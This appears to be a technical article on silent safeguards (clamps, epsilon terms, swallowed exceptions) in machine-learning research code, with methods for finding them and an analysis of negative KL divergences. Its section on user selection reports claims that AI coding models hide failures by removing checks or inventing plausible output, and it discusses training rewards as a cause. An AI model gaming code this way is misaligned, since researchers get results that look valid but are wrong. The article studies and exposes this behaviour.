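Clamping x before computing the loss −log(x) is sensible for keeping a training run going. If x reaches zero after hours of training, the program fails, and the error message may not point to the line responsible. In a measurement, however, the lower limit caps the loss at 23.0, and the upper limit can hide a bug. For example, a faulty probability of 5 becomes 1, which gives a perfect loss of 0. A clamp on cosine similarity can also hide a bug.

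The catalogue also recommends a form of normalization, telling developers to check that they have scaled their data before using methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. An assistant following this advice in an interpretability script may rescale every neuron's activations to the same spread. A neuron that hardly varies then counts as much as one that varies a lot, which changes the directions the method finds.

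The same catalogue gives the opposite advice on default values. It recommends filling a new, empty column with NaN instead of zeros or empty strings, so that missing entries stay detectable. It also recommends declaring data types when loading a file, because a program may otherwise continue silently with unexpected input. A model that learned only from guidance like this would add clamps and scaling steps but avoid substitute values. However, ordinary human code follows such guidance less consistently, and one catalogue can't show what a model's training data contained.

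If imitation is the main cause, a model should add safeguards about as often as people do in similar code, even before any RL. In an earlier test by Li and colleagues, small open models wrote exception handlers about as often as the human programmers did, which fits this explanation.

Imitation is a weaker explanation for the unnecessary guards that *ParanoiaEval* found in recent agents, but it may still account for some of them. Much public code belongs to applications and libraries, where a handler is often the right choice. A model that writes a research script in the style of a web application will add too many handlers for an experiment, even if it adds no more than the average programmer whose code it learned from.

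### Selection by users

The third explanation comes from Jamie Twiss, chief executive of Carrington Labs, which builds risk models for lenders. In a guest article for IEEE Spectrum, quoted by birdwatcher (2026), Twiss argues that recent models often produce code that seems to run successfully but doesn't do what the user wanted. He says they avoid crashes by methods such as removing safety checks or inventing output in the expected format. According to AI Frontier's *GPT-5 Is Getting Worse at Code* (2026), the proposed cause is that laboratories trained newer models on signals of whether users accepted the code. If many users accept any code that runs, this training teaches the model to avoid crashes whether or not the code is correct.

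Twiss tested this by asking models to fix a program that refers to a column missing from its data table, as hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) describes. No edit to the program can supply the missing data, so a good answer points out the problem. Older models tended to do that or add a check. According to AI Frontier, the test covered nine versions of ChatGPT and Claude. GPT-4 handled the task well in all 10 trials and GPT-4.1 in 9 of 10, while GPT-5 gave a plausible but wrong solution every time.

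A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, but repeated trials of one task show only how the models handle that task. The test also doesn't show what caused the difference. GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in much more than their exposure to user feedback, and RL with automated tests could have produced the same result. Newer models may also take requests more literally, and a request to fix an error message, taken literally, is a request to make the message go away. All the models in the test date from before 2026.

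Some evidence points against user selection, at least among experts. Experienced developers in the *ParanoiaEval* study were much less willing to accept outputs with unnecessary protection than outputs without it. Training on the choices of people like these would discourage unnecessary safeguards. Twiss's explanation therefore depends on users running the code without reading it closely, which is plausible for people with little programming experience. It also depends on laboratories giving acceptance data significant weight in training, and comparing finished models can't show whether they do.

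### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The most useful comparison would test one model at several stages of its training. A laboratory could save the model after pretraining (the stage in which it learns to predict text) and after each later stage, then give every saved version the same numerical tasks, such as computing a KL divergence or training a classifier on a network's internal values. In this table, "training reward" means scores from automated tests or hired raters and excludes user acceptance, which is also a kind of reward.

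| Comparison | If training reward is the cause | If imitation is the cause | If user selection is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model against human code for the same tasks | No clear prediction | Similar rates | No clear prediction |
| Same model before and after RL with automated tests | More silent safeguards after | Little change | Little change |
| RL with tests that require errors on bad input, against RL without them | Fewer swallowed exceptions with such tests | Little difference | Little difference |
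| Same model before and after training on user acceptance | Little change | Little change | More silent safeguards after |

The third comparison would give the strongest evidence about reward, because it changes only the tests, not the model, the tasks or the amount of training. If the rate of swallowed exceptions did not change, the reward explanation would be doubtful.

Pretrained models don't follow instructions reliably, so every version should complete the same half-written files. RL may also make a model write longer programs, which would raise the number of safeguards per file even if the model were no more inclined to add them. Researchers should therefore count safeguards per risky operation, such as a logarithm, division or file read. They should also count checks that raise an error separately from safeguards that return a value, since the two should move in opposite directions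 if the reward explanation is right.

Outside researchers could run a smaller version with open models. Comparing ordinary code from Redwood's two models with code from their unmodified counterparts would show how additional RL on unit tests affects safeguards, although both originals had already been through their developers' own training. Apollo Research has also released its synthetic documents, as announced in the forum post *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Other teams could use them to test defensive coding separately from the other two styles.

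For now, imitation is enough to explain routine epsilon terms and clamps, since human programmers write and recommend them. The reward explanation is more persuasive for handlers that hide errors, because it accounts for both the extra handlers and the missing checks. However, the evidence for it is indirect.

The difference matters to a reviewer because the two causes are likely to put safeguards in different places. Imitated safeguards are likely to appear where people usually put them, around logarithms and denominators, with familiar constants such as 1e-8. A model that has learned to avoid visible failure is likely to add safeguards wherever its code fails during testing, which may be where the bug is. If an agent runs a script, gets a NaN and then adds an epsilon term, that term deserves more suspicion than an identical one in the first draft.

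## Finding safeguards in a research codebase

A reviewer can find most silent safeguards in four steps: read the assistant's changes, search the code for known patterns, scan its syntax tree, and run it with counters in place. Each step takes more work than the last and can find safeguards that the earlier ones missed. The result is an inventory with one row per safeguard. An AI reviewer can help but shouldn't replace the search, since the one tested in *AIRA* passed most of the checks that the scanner had marked as failed.

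### The assistant's diffs

A *diff* lists the lines that a change adds and removes. Comparing each diff with the request that prompted it shows whether the researcher asked for a given line, which the code alone can't show. If the researcher asked for a faster data loader and the diff also adds a clamp, the clamp goes into the inventory as unrequested.

Diffs also show deleted code. An assistant may remove an `assert` or change `strict=True` to `strict=False`, and searching the current files won't show that a check used to be there.

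In Git, `git log -p -S"clamp(" -- probe.py` lists the commits that added or removed a clamp in that file, and `git blame probe.py` gives the latest commit to touch each line. If an agent wrote the whole file in one commit, later edits to the file are more informative. The agent's session log may show which edits followed a failed run.

A reviewer could easily overlook one added clamp in a diff with hundreds of other edits, and automated tools can produce diffs that large. *Ruff v0.16.0* (Willison, 2026) describes running the code checker Ruff on one project with automatic fixes turned on, which fixed 1,538 problems.

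### The pattern search

The next step is a text search of the whole repository, including notebooks and configuration files. JAX, a numerical library from Google, copies most of NumPy's function names, so the two share a column.

| Safeguard | PyTorch | NumPy and JAX | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp | `clamp`, `clip`, `minimum`, `maximum`, `hardtanh` | `clip`, `minimum`, `maximum`, `lax.clamp` | `clip` |
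| Added constant | `+ 1e-`, `eps`, `finfo` | `+ 1e-`, `eps`, `finfo` | `+ 1e-` |
| Replaced invalid value | `nan_to_num`, `masked_fill`, `where` with `isfinite` | `nan_to_num`, `where` with `isfinite` | `fillna`, `interpolate` |
| Ignored invalid value | `nanmean`, `nansum` | `nanmean`, `nanstd`, `errstate` | `dropna`, `skipna` |
| Normalization | `normalize`, `norm`, `std` | `linalg.norm`, `std`, `standardize` | `std`, `rank` |
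| Lenient loading or parsing | `strict=False` | `genfromtxt` | `errors="coerce"`, `on_bad_lines="skip"` |
| Skipped batch | `continue` near `isfinite` | `continue` near `isfinite`, `apply_if_finite` | |

With `strict=False`, PyTorch's `load_state_dict` returns a list of the weights it couldn't match instead of raising an error. If the code ignores that list, the unmatched layers keep their starting values, which are usually random. In pandas, `to_numeric(scores, errors="coerce")` turns a score written as "0,85" into NaN.

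Some patterns to search for are part of Python itself, including `except`, `suppress`, `continue`, and three ways of supplying a default: `.get(key, default)`, `getattr(object, name, default)` and `value or default`. A default can hide a misspelled setting. For example, `cfg.get("layer", 12)` returns 12 if the configuration file contains `layers: 20` instead of `layer: 20`. The `or` form also overrides valid zeros, so `cfg.temperature or 1.0` turns a deliberate temperature of 0 into 1.

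Some safeguards found by a search do nothing. Zhang and colleagues found a program that called `np.clip()` without assigning the result, so its values never changed. They also warn that NaN is not equal to itself, so a check such as `if loss == np.nan` is never true. Both kinds of safeguard belong in the inventory, because the next person to edit the code may assume they work.

On six company systems, the scanner in *AIRA* reported 4,120 findings in 1,643 files. A reviewer who can't check every finding should start with the files that turn the model's output into the reported number.

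### Syntax trees and lint rules

A *syntax tree* represents a program as nested parts, such as calls, additions and exception handlers. A script can search the tree for any addition inside a logarithm, whatever the constant's name, which is difficult with a text search.

*Linters* are ready-made checkers, many of which work on the syntax tree. Two common ones for Python are Pylint and Ruff, which is made by the company Astral. Both have rules for exception handlers, as does CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool:

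| Rule | Flags | Does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Ruff E722, Pylint W0702 | `except:` | `except Exception:` |
| Ruff BLE001 | `except Exception:`, `except BaseException:` | `except:`, and handlers that re-raise or log the error |
| Pylint W0718 | `except Exception:` | `except ValueError:` and other specific types |
| Ruff S110, S112 | broad handlers with only `pass` or `continue` | handlers that return a value |
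| CodeQL py/empty-except | empty handlers | handlers that return a value |

A project's settings determine whether it gets these warnings. In July 2026, Astral increased Ruff's default rules from 59 to 413. Under the new defaults, in one of Willison's projects, BLE001 flagged a handler that returns False if a database query fails for any reason. Projects on older versions can request the rules by name with `ruff check --select E722,BLE001,S110,S112`.

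Code can pass Ruff's checks and still contain fallbacks. The rule described in Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)* exempts handlers that log the error, and the July release extended the exemption to more logging methods. A handler that logs an error and returns a score of 0.0 therefore passes the check. Astral's *try-except-pass (S110)* suggests logging the exception, so an assistant told to clear the warnings may add a log call and leave the fallback in place. Another Ruff rule, SIM105 in Astral's *Rules*, recommends replacing `try`, `except` and `pass` with `suppress`, which leaves no `except` clause for BLE001 or S110 to flag. Reviewers should also search for `noqa`, `ruff: ignore` and `pylint: disable` comments, which turn warnings off.

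The advice in Pylint's *bare-except / W0702* has a similar gap. It recommends `except Exception:` for catching all program errors, but Pylint's *broad-exception-caught / W0718* warns that this form can hide bugs, so both rules need to be on.

None of these rules flags a numerical clamp. A linter can flag an empty handler from its form alone because an empty handler is nearly always questionable. But a harmful clamp looks the same as a harmless one, and whether it does harm depends on the values that reach it and on what the experiment measures. Ruff's four NumPy rules cover only outdated names and old-style random numbers. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study of 74 machine-learning projects in which Pylint couldn't reliably tell whether code used the main libraries correctly.

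A team can add its own rules. The rule in Astral's *banned-api (TID251)* lets a project list functions such as `torch.clamp` for Ruff to flag. This catches `torch.clamp(x)` but not `x.clamp()`, because Ruff doesn't identify `x` as a tensor. Semgrep, a search tool whose patterns look like code, finds the second form with the pattern `$X.clamp(...)`. It can also find broad exception handlers that return a value, whether or not they log the error first.

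For additions and divisions, a short script using Python's `ast` module is enough:

```python
import ast, sys

def name(call):                    # torch.log(x) and x.log() both give "log"
    return getattr(call.func, "attr", getattr(call.func, "id", ""))

for n in ast.walk(ast.parse(open(sys.argv[1]).read())):
    parts = list(ast.walk(n))
    if isinstance(n, ast.ExceptHandler):
        if not any(isinstance(m, ast.Raise) for m in parts):
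            print(n.lineno, "handler that never raises")
    if isinstance(n, ast.Call) and name(n) in {"log", "sqrt"}:
        if any(isinstance(m, ast.Add) for m in parts):
            print(n.lineno, "addition inside a log or square root")
    if isinstance(n, ast.BinOp) and isinstance(n.op, ast.Div):
        if any(isinstance(m, ast.Call) and name(m) in {"norm", "std"}
               for m in ast.walk(n.right)):
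            print(n.lineno, "division by a length or spread")
```

Unlike BLE001, the handler check covers handlers that catch specific exception types and handlers that log. The script reads one file at a time, so it can't trace a value into another module.

### Safeguards inside libraries

Libraries contain safeguards too, and these don't appear in the project's own code. Four common PyTorch operations have a default epsilon:

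| Operation | Default | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (`LayerNorm`) | 1e-5 | added to the variance, inside the square root |
| Cosine similarity (`CosineSimilarity`) | 1e-8 | lower limit in the denominator |
| Vector normalization (`functional.normalize`) | 1e-12 | lower limit on the vector's length |
| Adam, a standard training algorithm | 1e-8 | added to the denominator of each weight update |

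The first value comes from the current PyTorch documentation page for *LayerNorm*. The other three are long-standing defaults, but Zhang and colleagues warn that library defaults can change between versions, so a reviewer should confirm them in the installed version, for example with `inspect.signature(torch.optim.Adam)`. Models may also set their own values, so a reviewer may also want to print the `eps` attribute of every layer in a loaded model (some layers call it `variance_epsilon`).

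The position of the constant matters as much as its size. By default, PyTorch's LayerNorm adds 1e-5 to the variance, while the LayerNorm in AllenNLP, an older language-processing library, adds 1e-6 to the standard deviation. If the inputs have a variance of 1e-6, their standard deviation is 0.001. PyTorch then divides by √(1e-6 + 1e-5), or about 0.0033, and the output has a standard deviation of 0.30 before any learned scaling. AllenNLP divides by 0.001001, which gives 0.999.

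Other library safeguards have no epsilon to look for:

- pandas leaves NaN out of `mean`, `sum` and `std` by default.
- PyTorch's `BCELoss`, a loss for yes-or-no predictions, doesn't let its logarithms fall below −100.
- `GradScaler`, PyTorch's tool for 16-bit training, skips the weight update when a gradient is infinite or NaN.
- JAX clamps an array index that is out of range when reading, so asking for element 11 of a 10-element array returns the last element.

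### Counters by condition

Static searches show where a safeguard could act. To find out how often it does, the reviewer adds a counter and runs the experiment:

```python
from collections import Counter
seen, acted = Counter(), Counter()

def record(site, condition, hit):      # hit: True or False for each case
    hit = torch.as_tensor(hit)
    seen[site, condition] += hit.numel()
    acted[site, condition] += int(hit.sum())
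```

For a clamp between −10 and 10 on a table of activations with one row per case, the call goes just before the clamp:

```python
record("clamp", condition, (x.abs() > 10).any(dim=-1))
x = x.clamp(-10, 10)
```

As with `nan_to_num`, the test has to run before the clamp, while the original values still exist. Comparing the values before and after the clamp would work less well, because a NaN passes through unchanged but is not equal to itself, so it would be counted as a change.

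Because of the `any`, the counter records how many cases contain a changed number instead of how many numbers changed, and the two rates can be very different. If a clamp changes each activation independently with probability 0.1%, and each case has 4,096 activations, then it changes at least one activation in 98% of cases (1 − 0.999^4096).

Each kind of safeguard needs its own rule for what counts as acting. For an exception handler, the counter should include successful attempts as well as failures, and the code should save the error's type and message, because 40 identical errors probably have one cause. An epsilon term is part of every calculation, so its counter should include only cases where the term changes the result by more than a chosen tolerance. For the loss −log(p + 1e-8), a tolerance of 0.001 means counting probabilities below about 1e-5.

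The code should pass the condition to `record` explicitly, because a global variable can hold the wrong label when several conditions run at once. Saving the identifiers of the affected cases also makes it easier to test whether the safeguard changed the result.

Counters can fail silently too. PyTorch's data loader can run in several processes, each with its own copy of the counter, so the main program never receives the counts from those processes. In JAX, a compiled function runs its Python code only when JAX first traces it, so a counter inside the function may stop at 1. In both cases, the function should return the flags along with its data. Before trusting a count of zero, the reviewer should feed in one value that must trigger the safeguard and check that the count rises.

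To catch safeguards that every other step has missed, the reviewer also compares the number of cases that entered each condition with the number that contributed to its final average. If the two differ, something dropped cases along the way.

### A worked example

The script below trains a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a network's activations, to predict whether a statement is true. Each file holds the activations for one statement and a label of 0 or 1. After training, the script compares the probe's average loss on plain prompts with its loss when the researcher steers the model by adding a direction to its activations. The comments mark five planted safeguards.

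```python
 1  import pandas as pd
 2  import torch
 3  from glob import glob
 4  from common import TINY                     # common.py sets TINY = 1e-8
 5
 6  def load(folder):
 7      data = []
 8      for path in sorted(glob(f"{folder}/*.pt")):
 9          try:
10              item = torch.load(path)
11              data.append((item["acts"].float(), item["label"]))
12          except Exception:                   # swallowed exception
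13              continue
14      x = torch.stack([a for a, _ in data])
15      x = x.clamp(-10, 10)                    # clamp
16      x = x / x.norm(dim=-1, keepdim=True)    # normalization
17      return x, torch.tensor([b for _, b in data])
18
19  def loss(probe, x, y):
20      p = torch.sigmoid(probe(x).squeeze(-1))
21      p = torch.where(y == 1, p, 1 - p)
22      return -torch.log(p + TINY)             # epsilon term
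23
24  x, y = load("train")
25  probe = torch.nn.Linear(x.shape[1], 1)
26  opt = torch.optim.Adam(probe.parameters(), lr=0.01)
27  for _ in range(500):
28      opt.zero_grad()
29      loss(probe, x, y).mean().backward()
30      opt.step()
31
32  tables = []
33  for cond in ["plain", "steered"]:
34      x, y = load(cond)
35      values = loss(probe, x, y).detach().numpy()
36      tables.append(pd.DataFrame({"condition": cond, "loss": values}))
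37  print(pd.concat(tables).groupby("condition")["loss"].mean())  # skips NaN
```

Suppose the researcher asked for a probe on unit-length activations and the assistant wrote the script in one commit. A later commit, titled "fix dtype error", added `.float()` on line 11 and the clamp on line 15. Fixing a dtype error explains the `.float()` but not the clamp, so someone comparing the diff with the title can spot the clamp as an unexplained change.

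The pattern search finds the handler on line 12 and the normalization on line 16. It also returns the `where` on line 21, which is a false alarm because that line only selects the probability of the correct label. The search misses the epsilon term because line 22 adds a named constant, and the constant's definition in `common.py`, `TINY = 1e-8`, matches none of the patterns. The syntax-tree scan reports lines 12, 16 and 22. Ruff's BLE001 and S112 and Pylint's W0718 would flag the handler but none of the other four safeguards.

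The remaining safeguard is on line 37, where `mean` looks like an ordinary average. Counting the cases reveals it, because the steered average includes fewer losses than the number of cases the loader returned.

With 1,000 files in each condition, the inventory might look like this (the counts are invented):

| Line | Trigger | Effect | Who requested it | Activation count, plain | Activation count, steered |
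|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Any error while reading a file | Leaves out the file | Nobody; first draft | 3 of 1,000 | 41 of 1,000 |
| 15 | An activation beyond ±10 | Replaces it with ±10 | Nobody; "fix dtype error" | 12 of 997 | 688 of 959 |
| 16 | Every case | Rescales activations to length 1 | The researcher | 997 of 997 | 959 of 959 |
| 22 | Probability below about 1e-5 | Lowers the loss and caps it at 18.4 | Nobody; first draft | 0 of 997 | 6 of 959 |
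| 37 | A loss of NaN | Leaves the case out of the average | Nobody; pandas default | 0 of 997 | 23 of 959 |

The printed average for the steered condition therefore covers 936 of its 1,000 files, compared with 997 for the plain condition. The clamp acted in 72% of the steered cases that loaded and 1% of the plain ones. It may also hide some overflows, because it changes an infinite activation to 10, whereas a NaN passes through and is among the 23 dropped cases. The training files need separate counts because the safeguards in `load` and `loss` also affect what the probe learns.

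## Judging a clamp

Activation counts measure how often a clamp acted, but not how much it changed the result. The size of the change depends on which values the clamp alters, whether it runs before or after averaging, and whether a later step needs gradients.

### Values, averages and gradients

On noisy measurements, a clamp with a limit on one side shifts the mean. Suppose the true value of a quantity is zero and each measurement adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Half the measurements are then negative, and in an average they cancel the positive half. If the code clamps each measurement at zero first, nothing cancels the positive half, and the expected mean is

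```
E[max(X, 0)] = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.40σ
```

More data does not remove this error. With 10,000 measurements, the standard error of the clamped mean is about 0.006σ, so the false mean of 0.40σ is almost 70 standard errors above zero.

Clamping only the final average does much less harm. The average of 10,000 measurements has noise of σ/100, so the same formula gives an error of 0.004σ, which shrinks further with more data. The two versions are easy to confuse in code, where `x.clamp(min=0).mean()` has the large error and `x.mean().clamp(min=0)` has the small one.

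The size of the error also depends on the true mean. If the true mean is σ instead of zero, clamping each item adds only 0.08σ. An experiment that compares a condition with mean zero to one with mean σ therefore measures a difference of 0.68σ instead of σ. Unequal noise can also create a difference between conditions whose true means are equal. If both true means are zero but one condition is twice as noisy, the clamped means are 0.40σ and 0.80σ.

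Radiation laboratories face the same problem. They subtract a background count from every reading, so about half of all blank samples give negative results. The Health Physics Society, a body of radiation-safety specialists, warns that leaving out the negative results makes blank samples look radioactive on average. For normal noise, dropping them gives a false mean of 0.80σ, twice the error from clamping. The Royal Society of Chemistry advises analysts to use unedited results for statistics, but accepts editing in reports to customers if the analyst explains the method. The equivalent in an experiment is to save the raw values and clamp only the plotted ones.

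Gradients matter when the clamp sits inside a loss, as with the clip at 1e-10 that caps −log(p) at about 23. Suppose p comes from a sigmoid, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for some score z. At z = −20 the loss is 20 and its gradient with respect to z is almost exactly −1, so training pushes z up. At z = −40 the true loss is 40 and the true gradient is still −1, but the clamped version gives a loss of 23 and a gradient of zero. Training then does nothing to correct the model's most confident mistakes. PyTorch's `logsigmoid` computes the logarithm from z directly and needs no clamp. (Some reinforcement learning methods clip on purpose to limit an update.)

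### Why a KL divergence can come out negative

The KL divergence between distributions P and Q is

```
KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ p · log(p / q)
```

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Interpretability researchers use it to measure how much a change to a model or its prompt alters the model's output. PyTorch users have nevertheless reported negative values since 2019, and the standard advice is to clamp them at zero. Yang and colleagues found five such reports. In 2022, someone replied to one of them that the negative value was due to numerical error, that removing the error from PyTorch's core would slow the library down, and that users could clamp the result. In the forum thread *Torch.nn.functional.kl_div doesn't work as expected*, a reply shows a value that is negative but equal to zero within numerical tolerance.

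Rounding is only one cause of negative values, and a clamp can seriously distort the result if they have another cause. A reply in *Negative values in unreduced kl_div result* confirms that individual terms of the KL divergence can correctly be negative. For P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.6, 0.4), the terms are −0.091 and 0.112, and the divergence is 0.020. Clamping each term at zero before adding gives 0.112, more than five times the correct value.

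Negative values can also come from a mistake in the call. PyTorch's `F.kl_div(input, target)` expects `input` to hold log-probabilities and computes `target * (target.log() - input)`. If the programmer passes ordinary probabilities instead, every term is zero or negative whatever the two distributions are, because `target.log()` is at most zero and `input` is at least zero. Clamping the sum at zero then gives a divergence of zero for every pair, which looks like perfect agreement.

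Sampling can also produce negative values. A language model defines probabilities over infinitely many possible texts, so researchers usually estimate the divergence by sampling texts from P and averaging log(p/q). Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate is right on average but can be negative in any one sample. Clamping each sampled value would introduce the same kind of bias as it did in the noise example.

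One alternative estimator, the average of r − 1 − log r with r = q/p, is never negative. According to the documentation of PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, it is unbiased only if the scored tokens came from the sampling distribution, and Amini and colleagues found that its variance can be unbounded. Their method computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in the sampled text, then adds up the results. The sum is never negative, is correct on average, and has a variance no higher than the simple estimate's. In tests on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning for positive film reviews, it gave the most stable estimates of the methods compared.

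### Rounding error between similar distributions

Yang and colleagues measured the rounding problem by running PyTorch's formulas for 18 families of distributions, along with `F.kl_div`, on about 8.5 million inputs. They compared each result with a reference from interval arithmetic, which gives guaranteed bounds on the true value. They tested the library's formulas and the advice people give about them, not code written by an assistant, though they used ChatGPT and Claude to help with their own code. The results are still relevant here because an assistant that adds a clamp to a KL divergence is following that advice.

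Rounding error becomes a problem when the two distributions are close. If they differ by a small relative amount δ, the divergence is usually on the order of δ². The usual formulas compute it by adding and subtracting much larger terms, often close to 1. Each term carries a rounding error of about the unit roundoff (6e-8 in fp32), which can be larger than the divergence itself.

The exponential distribution, which describes waiting times and has a single parameter called the rate, gives the simplest example. If r is the second rate divided by the first, then

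```
KL = r − log r − 1
```

For rates of 1 and 1.0001, the true divergence is about 5.0e-9, so r − log r should be 1.000000005. The next fp32 number above 1 is about 1.00000012, so the result rounds to 1 and the final subtraction gives exactly 0. PyTorch therefore returns a divergence of 0 for two different distributions, and a clamp at zero doesn't change that. With x = r − 1, the relative error is about 2u/x², where u is the unit roundoff. This error exceeds 100% when the rates differ by less than about 0.035%.

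Formulas with more terms can miss in either direction. A beta distribution describes uncertainty about a proportion, and comparing Beta(n+1, n) with Beta(n, n) shows how much one more success adds to the evidence. Yang and colleagues report these fp32 results:

| n | True KL | PyTorch's result | After a clamp at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5e-4 | −1.5e-3 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2.5e-5 | −5.6e-3 | 0 |
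| 100,000 | 2.5e-6 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The clamp turns the first two errors into plausible zeros and leaves the last one, which is more than 100,000 times too large, unchanged. A simulated experiment used this formula to decide which of ten options to test next. In seven of the eight settings, the choice was wrong in between 40% and 91% of the rounds.

Across the scalar families, with parameters in ordinary ranges, 86% of the fp32 results were off by at least 1% when the true divergence was between 1e-7 and 1e-6, but only 8% were negative. A clamp would therefore change about one in ten of the wrong values, and setting those to zero would still leave an error of 100%. For much smaller divergences, about three in ten results were negative and nearly all were wrong. In fp16, the same failure begins at divergences about 10,000 times larger, with 87% of results off by at least 1% between 1e-3 and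 1e-2.

The user who started *KL divergence negative with AMP* ran into the 16-bit version of the problem. More than 40% of the divergences were negative under automatic mixed precision, which runs part of a program in 16-bit formats, compared with less than 1% without it. In the thread's example, the true value is about 4.1e-6, but two PyTorch functions returned −8.8e-4 and −1.5e-4 in fp16.

Higher precision only moves the failure to smaller divergences. Two fp32 rates can have a relative difference as small as 2^(−24), and for such a pair the exponential formula can still be off by about 6% in 64-bit precision (fp64). Over the whole test set, evaluation in fp64 left 7% to 51% of the fp32 results significantly wrong in 22 of the 23 configurations.

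In those percentages, "significantly wrong" includes any result at least eight floating-point steps from the truth, and the test set contains many extremely small divergences. With a looser standard of 1% accuracy, fp64 gave almost no wrong results for the scalar families in ordinary ranges when the divergence was above 1e-9, so it is accurate enough for many experiments.

Once a 16-bit softmax has rounded the probabilities, no later step can recover what was lost, so the conversion to higher precision should come before the softmax. When Yang and colleagues evaluated the `F.kl_div` formula exactly on its rounded inputs, the result still differed by at least 1% from the divergence of the original model outputs in 40% to 99% of batches, depending on the configuration.

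### Circuit scores in GPT-2

In interpretability, a *circuit* is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. One way to find a circuit is to treat the model as a graph of components and score each edge, or connection, by replacing the value passing along it. The score is the KL divergence between the model's normal output and its output after the replacement. Most edges hardly matter for a given task, so most scores are tiny, and many fall in the range where the formula fails.

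Yang and colleagues tested this with the circuit-discovery library auto-circuit on four combinations of task and model. In the indirect-object task (IOI), the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. In the greater-than task, it must complete a span of years with a later year. The docstring task concerns the argument names in a Python function's description. For every edge, they compared the library's score with an fp64 calculation on the same *logits*, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%.

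| Task and model | Edges | Format | Wrong scores | Negative scores | Top 1,000 edges recovered | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 32,477 | fp32 | 19.3% | 1,449 | 100% | 1.00 |
| | | fp16 | 81.4% | 3 | 96.3% | 0.74 |
| | | bfloat16 | 2.5% | 3 | 84.9% | 0.99 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 32,477 | fp32 | 45.8% | 3,271 | 100% | 0.97 |
| | | fp16 | 6.8% | 2 | 69.8% | 0.95 |
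| Docstring, 4-layer model | 1,272 | fp32 | 2.4% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| | | fp16 | 54.2% | 10 | 95.9% | 0.98 |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | 29,999 | fp32 | 58.8% | 4,401 | 100% | 0.94 |
| | | fp16 | 81.1% | 338 | 37.5% | 0.47 |

In fp32, the errors have little effect on the edges researchers care about most. For IOI on GPT-2 small, every wrong score was below 1e-6, and the 1,000 highest-scoring edges were the same with either calculation in all four settings. The choice of calculation changes whether 84 of the 32,477 edges pass a threshold of 1e-6, but it changes none at 1e-4. The fp32 errors therefore matter for small edges and low thresholds, but they give no reason to doubt the main components of published circuits.

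In fp16, the errors also change the ranking of edges. On GPT-2 medium, only 375 of the library's top 1,000 edges were in the correct top 1,000. At a threshold of 1e-4, the correct scores select 17,192 edges, and the library's scores wrongly included or excluded 9,829 edges. Computing the divergence directly from the logits reduced that number to 3.

A clamp at zero would have changed only three of the roughly 26,400 wrong scores for IOI on GPT-2 small in fp16, because only three were negative. A counter on the clamp would have shown an activation rate of 0.01%, while four-fifths of the scores were wrong. In fp32, about a quarter of the wrong GPT-2 scores were negative. Auto-circuit's code for its general metrics does contain such a clamp, with a comment that numerical errors can cause tiny negative values.

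A better formula doesn't make a 16-bit circuit reliable either, because the model's 16-bit arithmetic adds noise to its outputs. The median score for IOI on GPT-2 small was 2.1e-4 in fp16 and 8.8e-7 in fp32. On GPT-2 medium, even exact scores for the fp16 model had a rank correlation of only 0.39 with the fp32 ranking. When Yang and colleagues ran the full search procedure, in which each decision to cut an edge affects the later ones, the better formula did not bring the 16-bit circuits measurably closer to the fp32 circuit. However, they ran each setting only once, on one batch of prompts, and scored only a 13% sample of the edges in GPT-2 medium. For circuit work, running the model in fp32 seems more important than repairing the formula.

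### Distillation and layer rankings

In *distillation*, a student network learns to match the output of a teacher. Yang and colleagues started small students as exact copies of their teachers, so the true loss and gradient were zero and any change in the students' weights had to come from numerical error. The weights changed in all 2,160 runs with PyTorch's losses and in none of the 720 runs with a divergence computed from the logits.

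The false gradient was only about 5e-8 in fp32, but the Adam optimizer scales small gradients up to full-size steps. After 300 steps at the highest learning rate, the student's most likely answer differed from the teacher's for 31% to 47% of inputs in fp32, and for 97% in fp16 with the largest vocabulary. About a quarter of the runs with PyTorch's losses began with a negative loss. A clamp would have blocked the false gradient at that first step, but not at any step where the loss was positive.

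Replacing `F.kl_div` alone did not change the trained weights, because the false gradient comes from the backward pass of `log_softmax`. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) found the same problem independently in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. Standard code computes the student's and the teacher's probabilities by slightly different sequences of operations and then subtracts them, so the gradient is not zero even when the logits are equal. In the paper's three-class example, where the logits differ by about 1e-7, one entry of the standard gradient is about a third of its correct size and another has the wrong sign. The paper's fix works from the difference between the two sets of logits.

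In the layer-ranking test, a clamp would have made the results worse. *Quantization* stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and engineers often leave the most sensitive layers at higher precision. Yang and colleagues quantized the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to 8 bits one at a time and ranked them by the resulting divergence. In fp16, `F.kl_div` returned a negative average for 24 of the 28 layers, but the ranking still had only 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order and identified the right eight layers to protect. Clamping the averages at zero would have tied those 24 layers and erased the order of 276 pairs. At most four layers would have had a positive score, too few to choose eight.

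Two of the function's settings also affected the ranking. By default, `F.kl_div` divides by the number of elements, including all 151,936 vocabulary entries, and in fp16 this made every layer's score exactly zero. PyTorch's documentation describes `batchmean` as the mathematically correct setting. It also recommends passing some targets as log-probabilities, but doing so in this test raised the number of misordered pairs from 19 to 35. In fp32, every method ranked all the layers correctly.

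### Replacing the formula

The repair is to rewrite each formula as a sum of terms that cannot be negative and to compute the small differences first. For the exponential distribution, a simple version takes two lines:

```python
x = (rate_q - rate_p) / rate_p
kl = x - torch.log1p(x)          # log1p(x) is log(1 + x), accurate for small x
```

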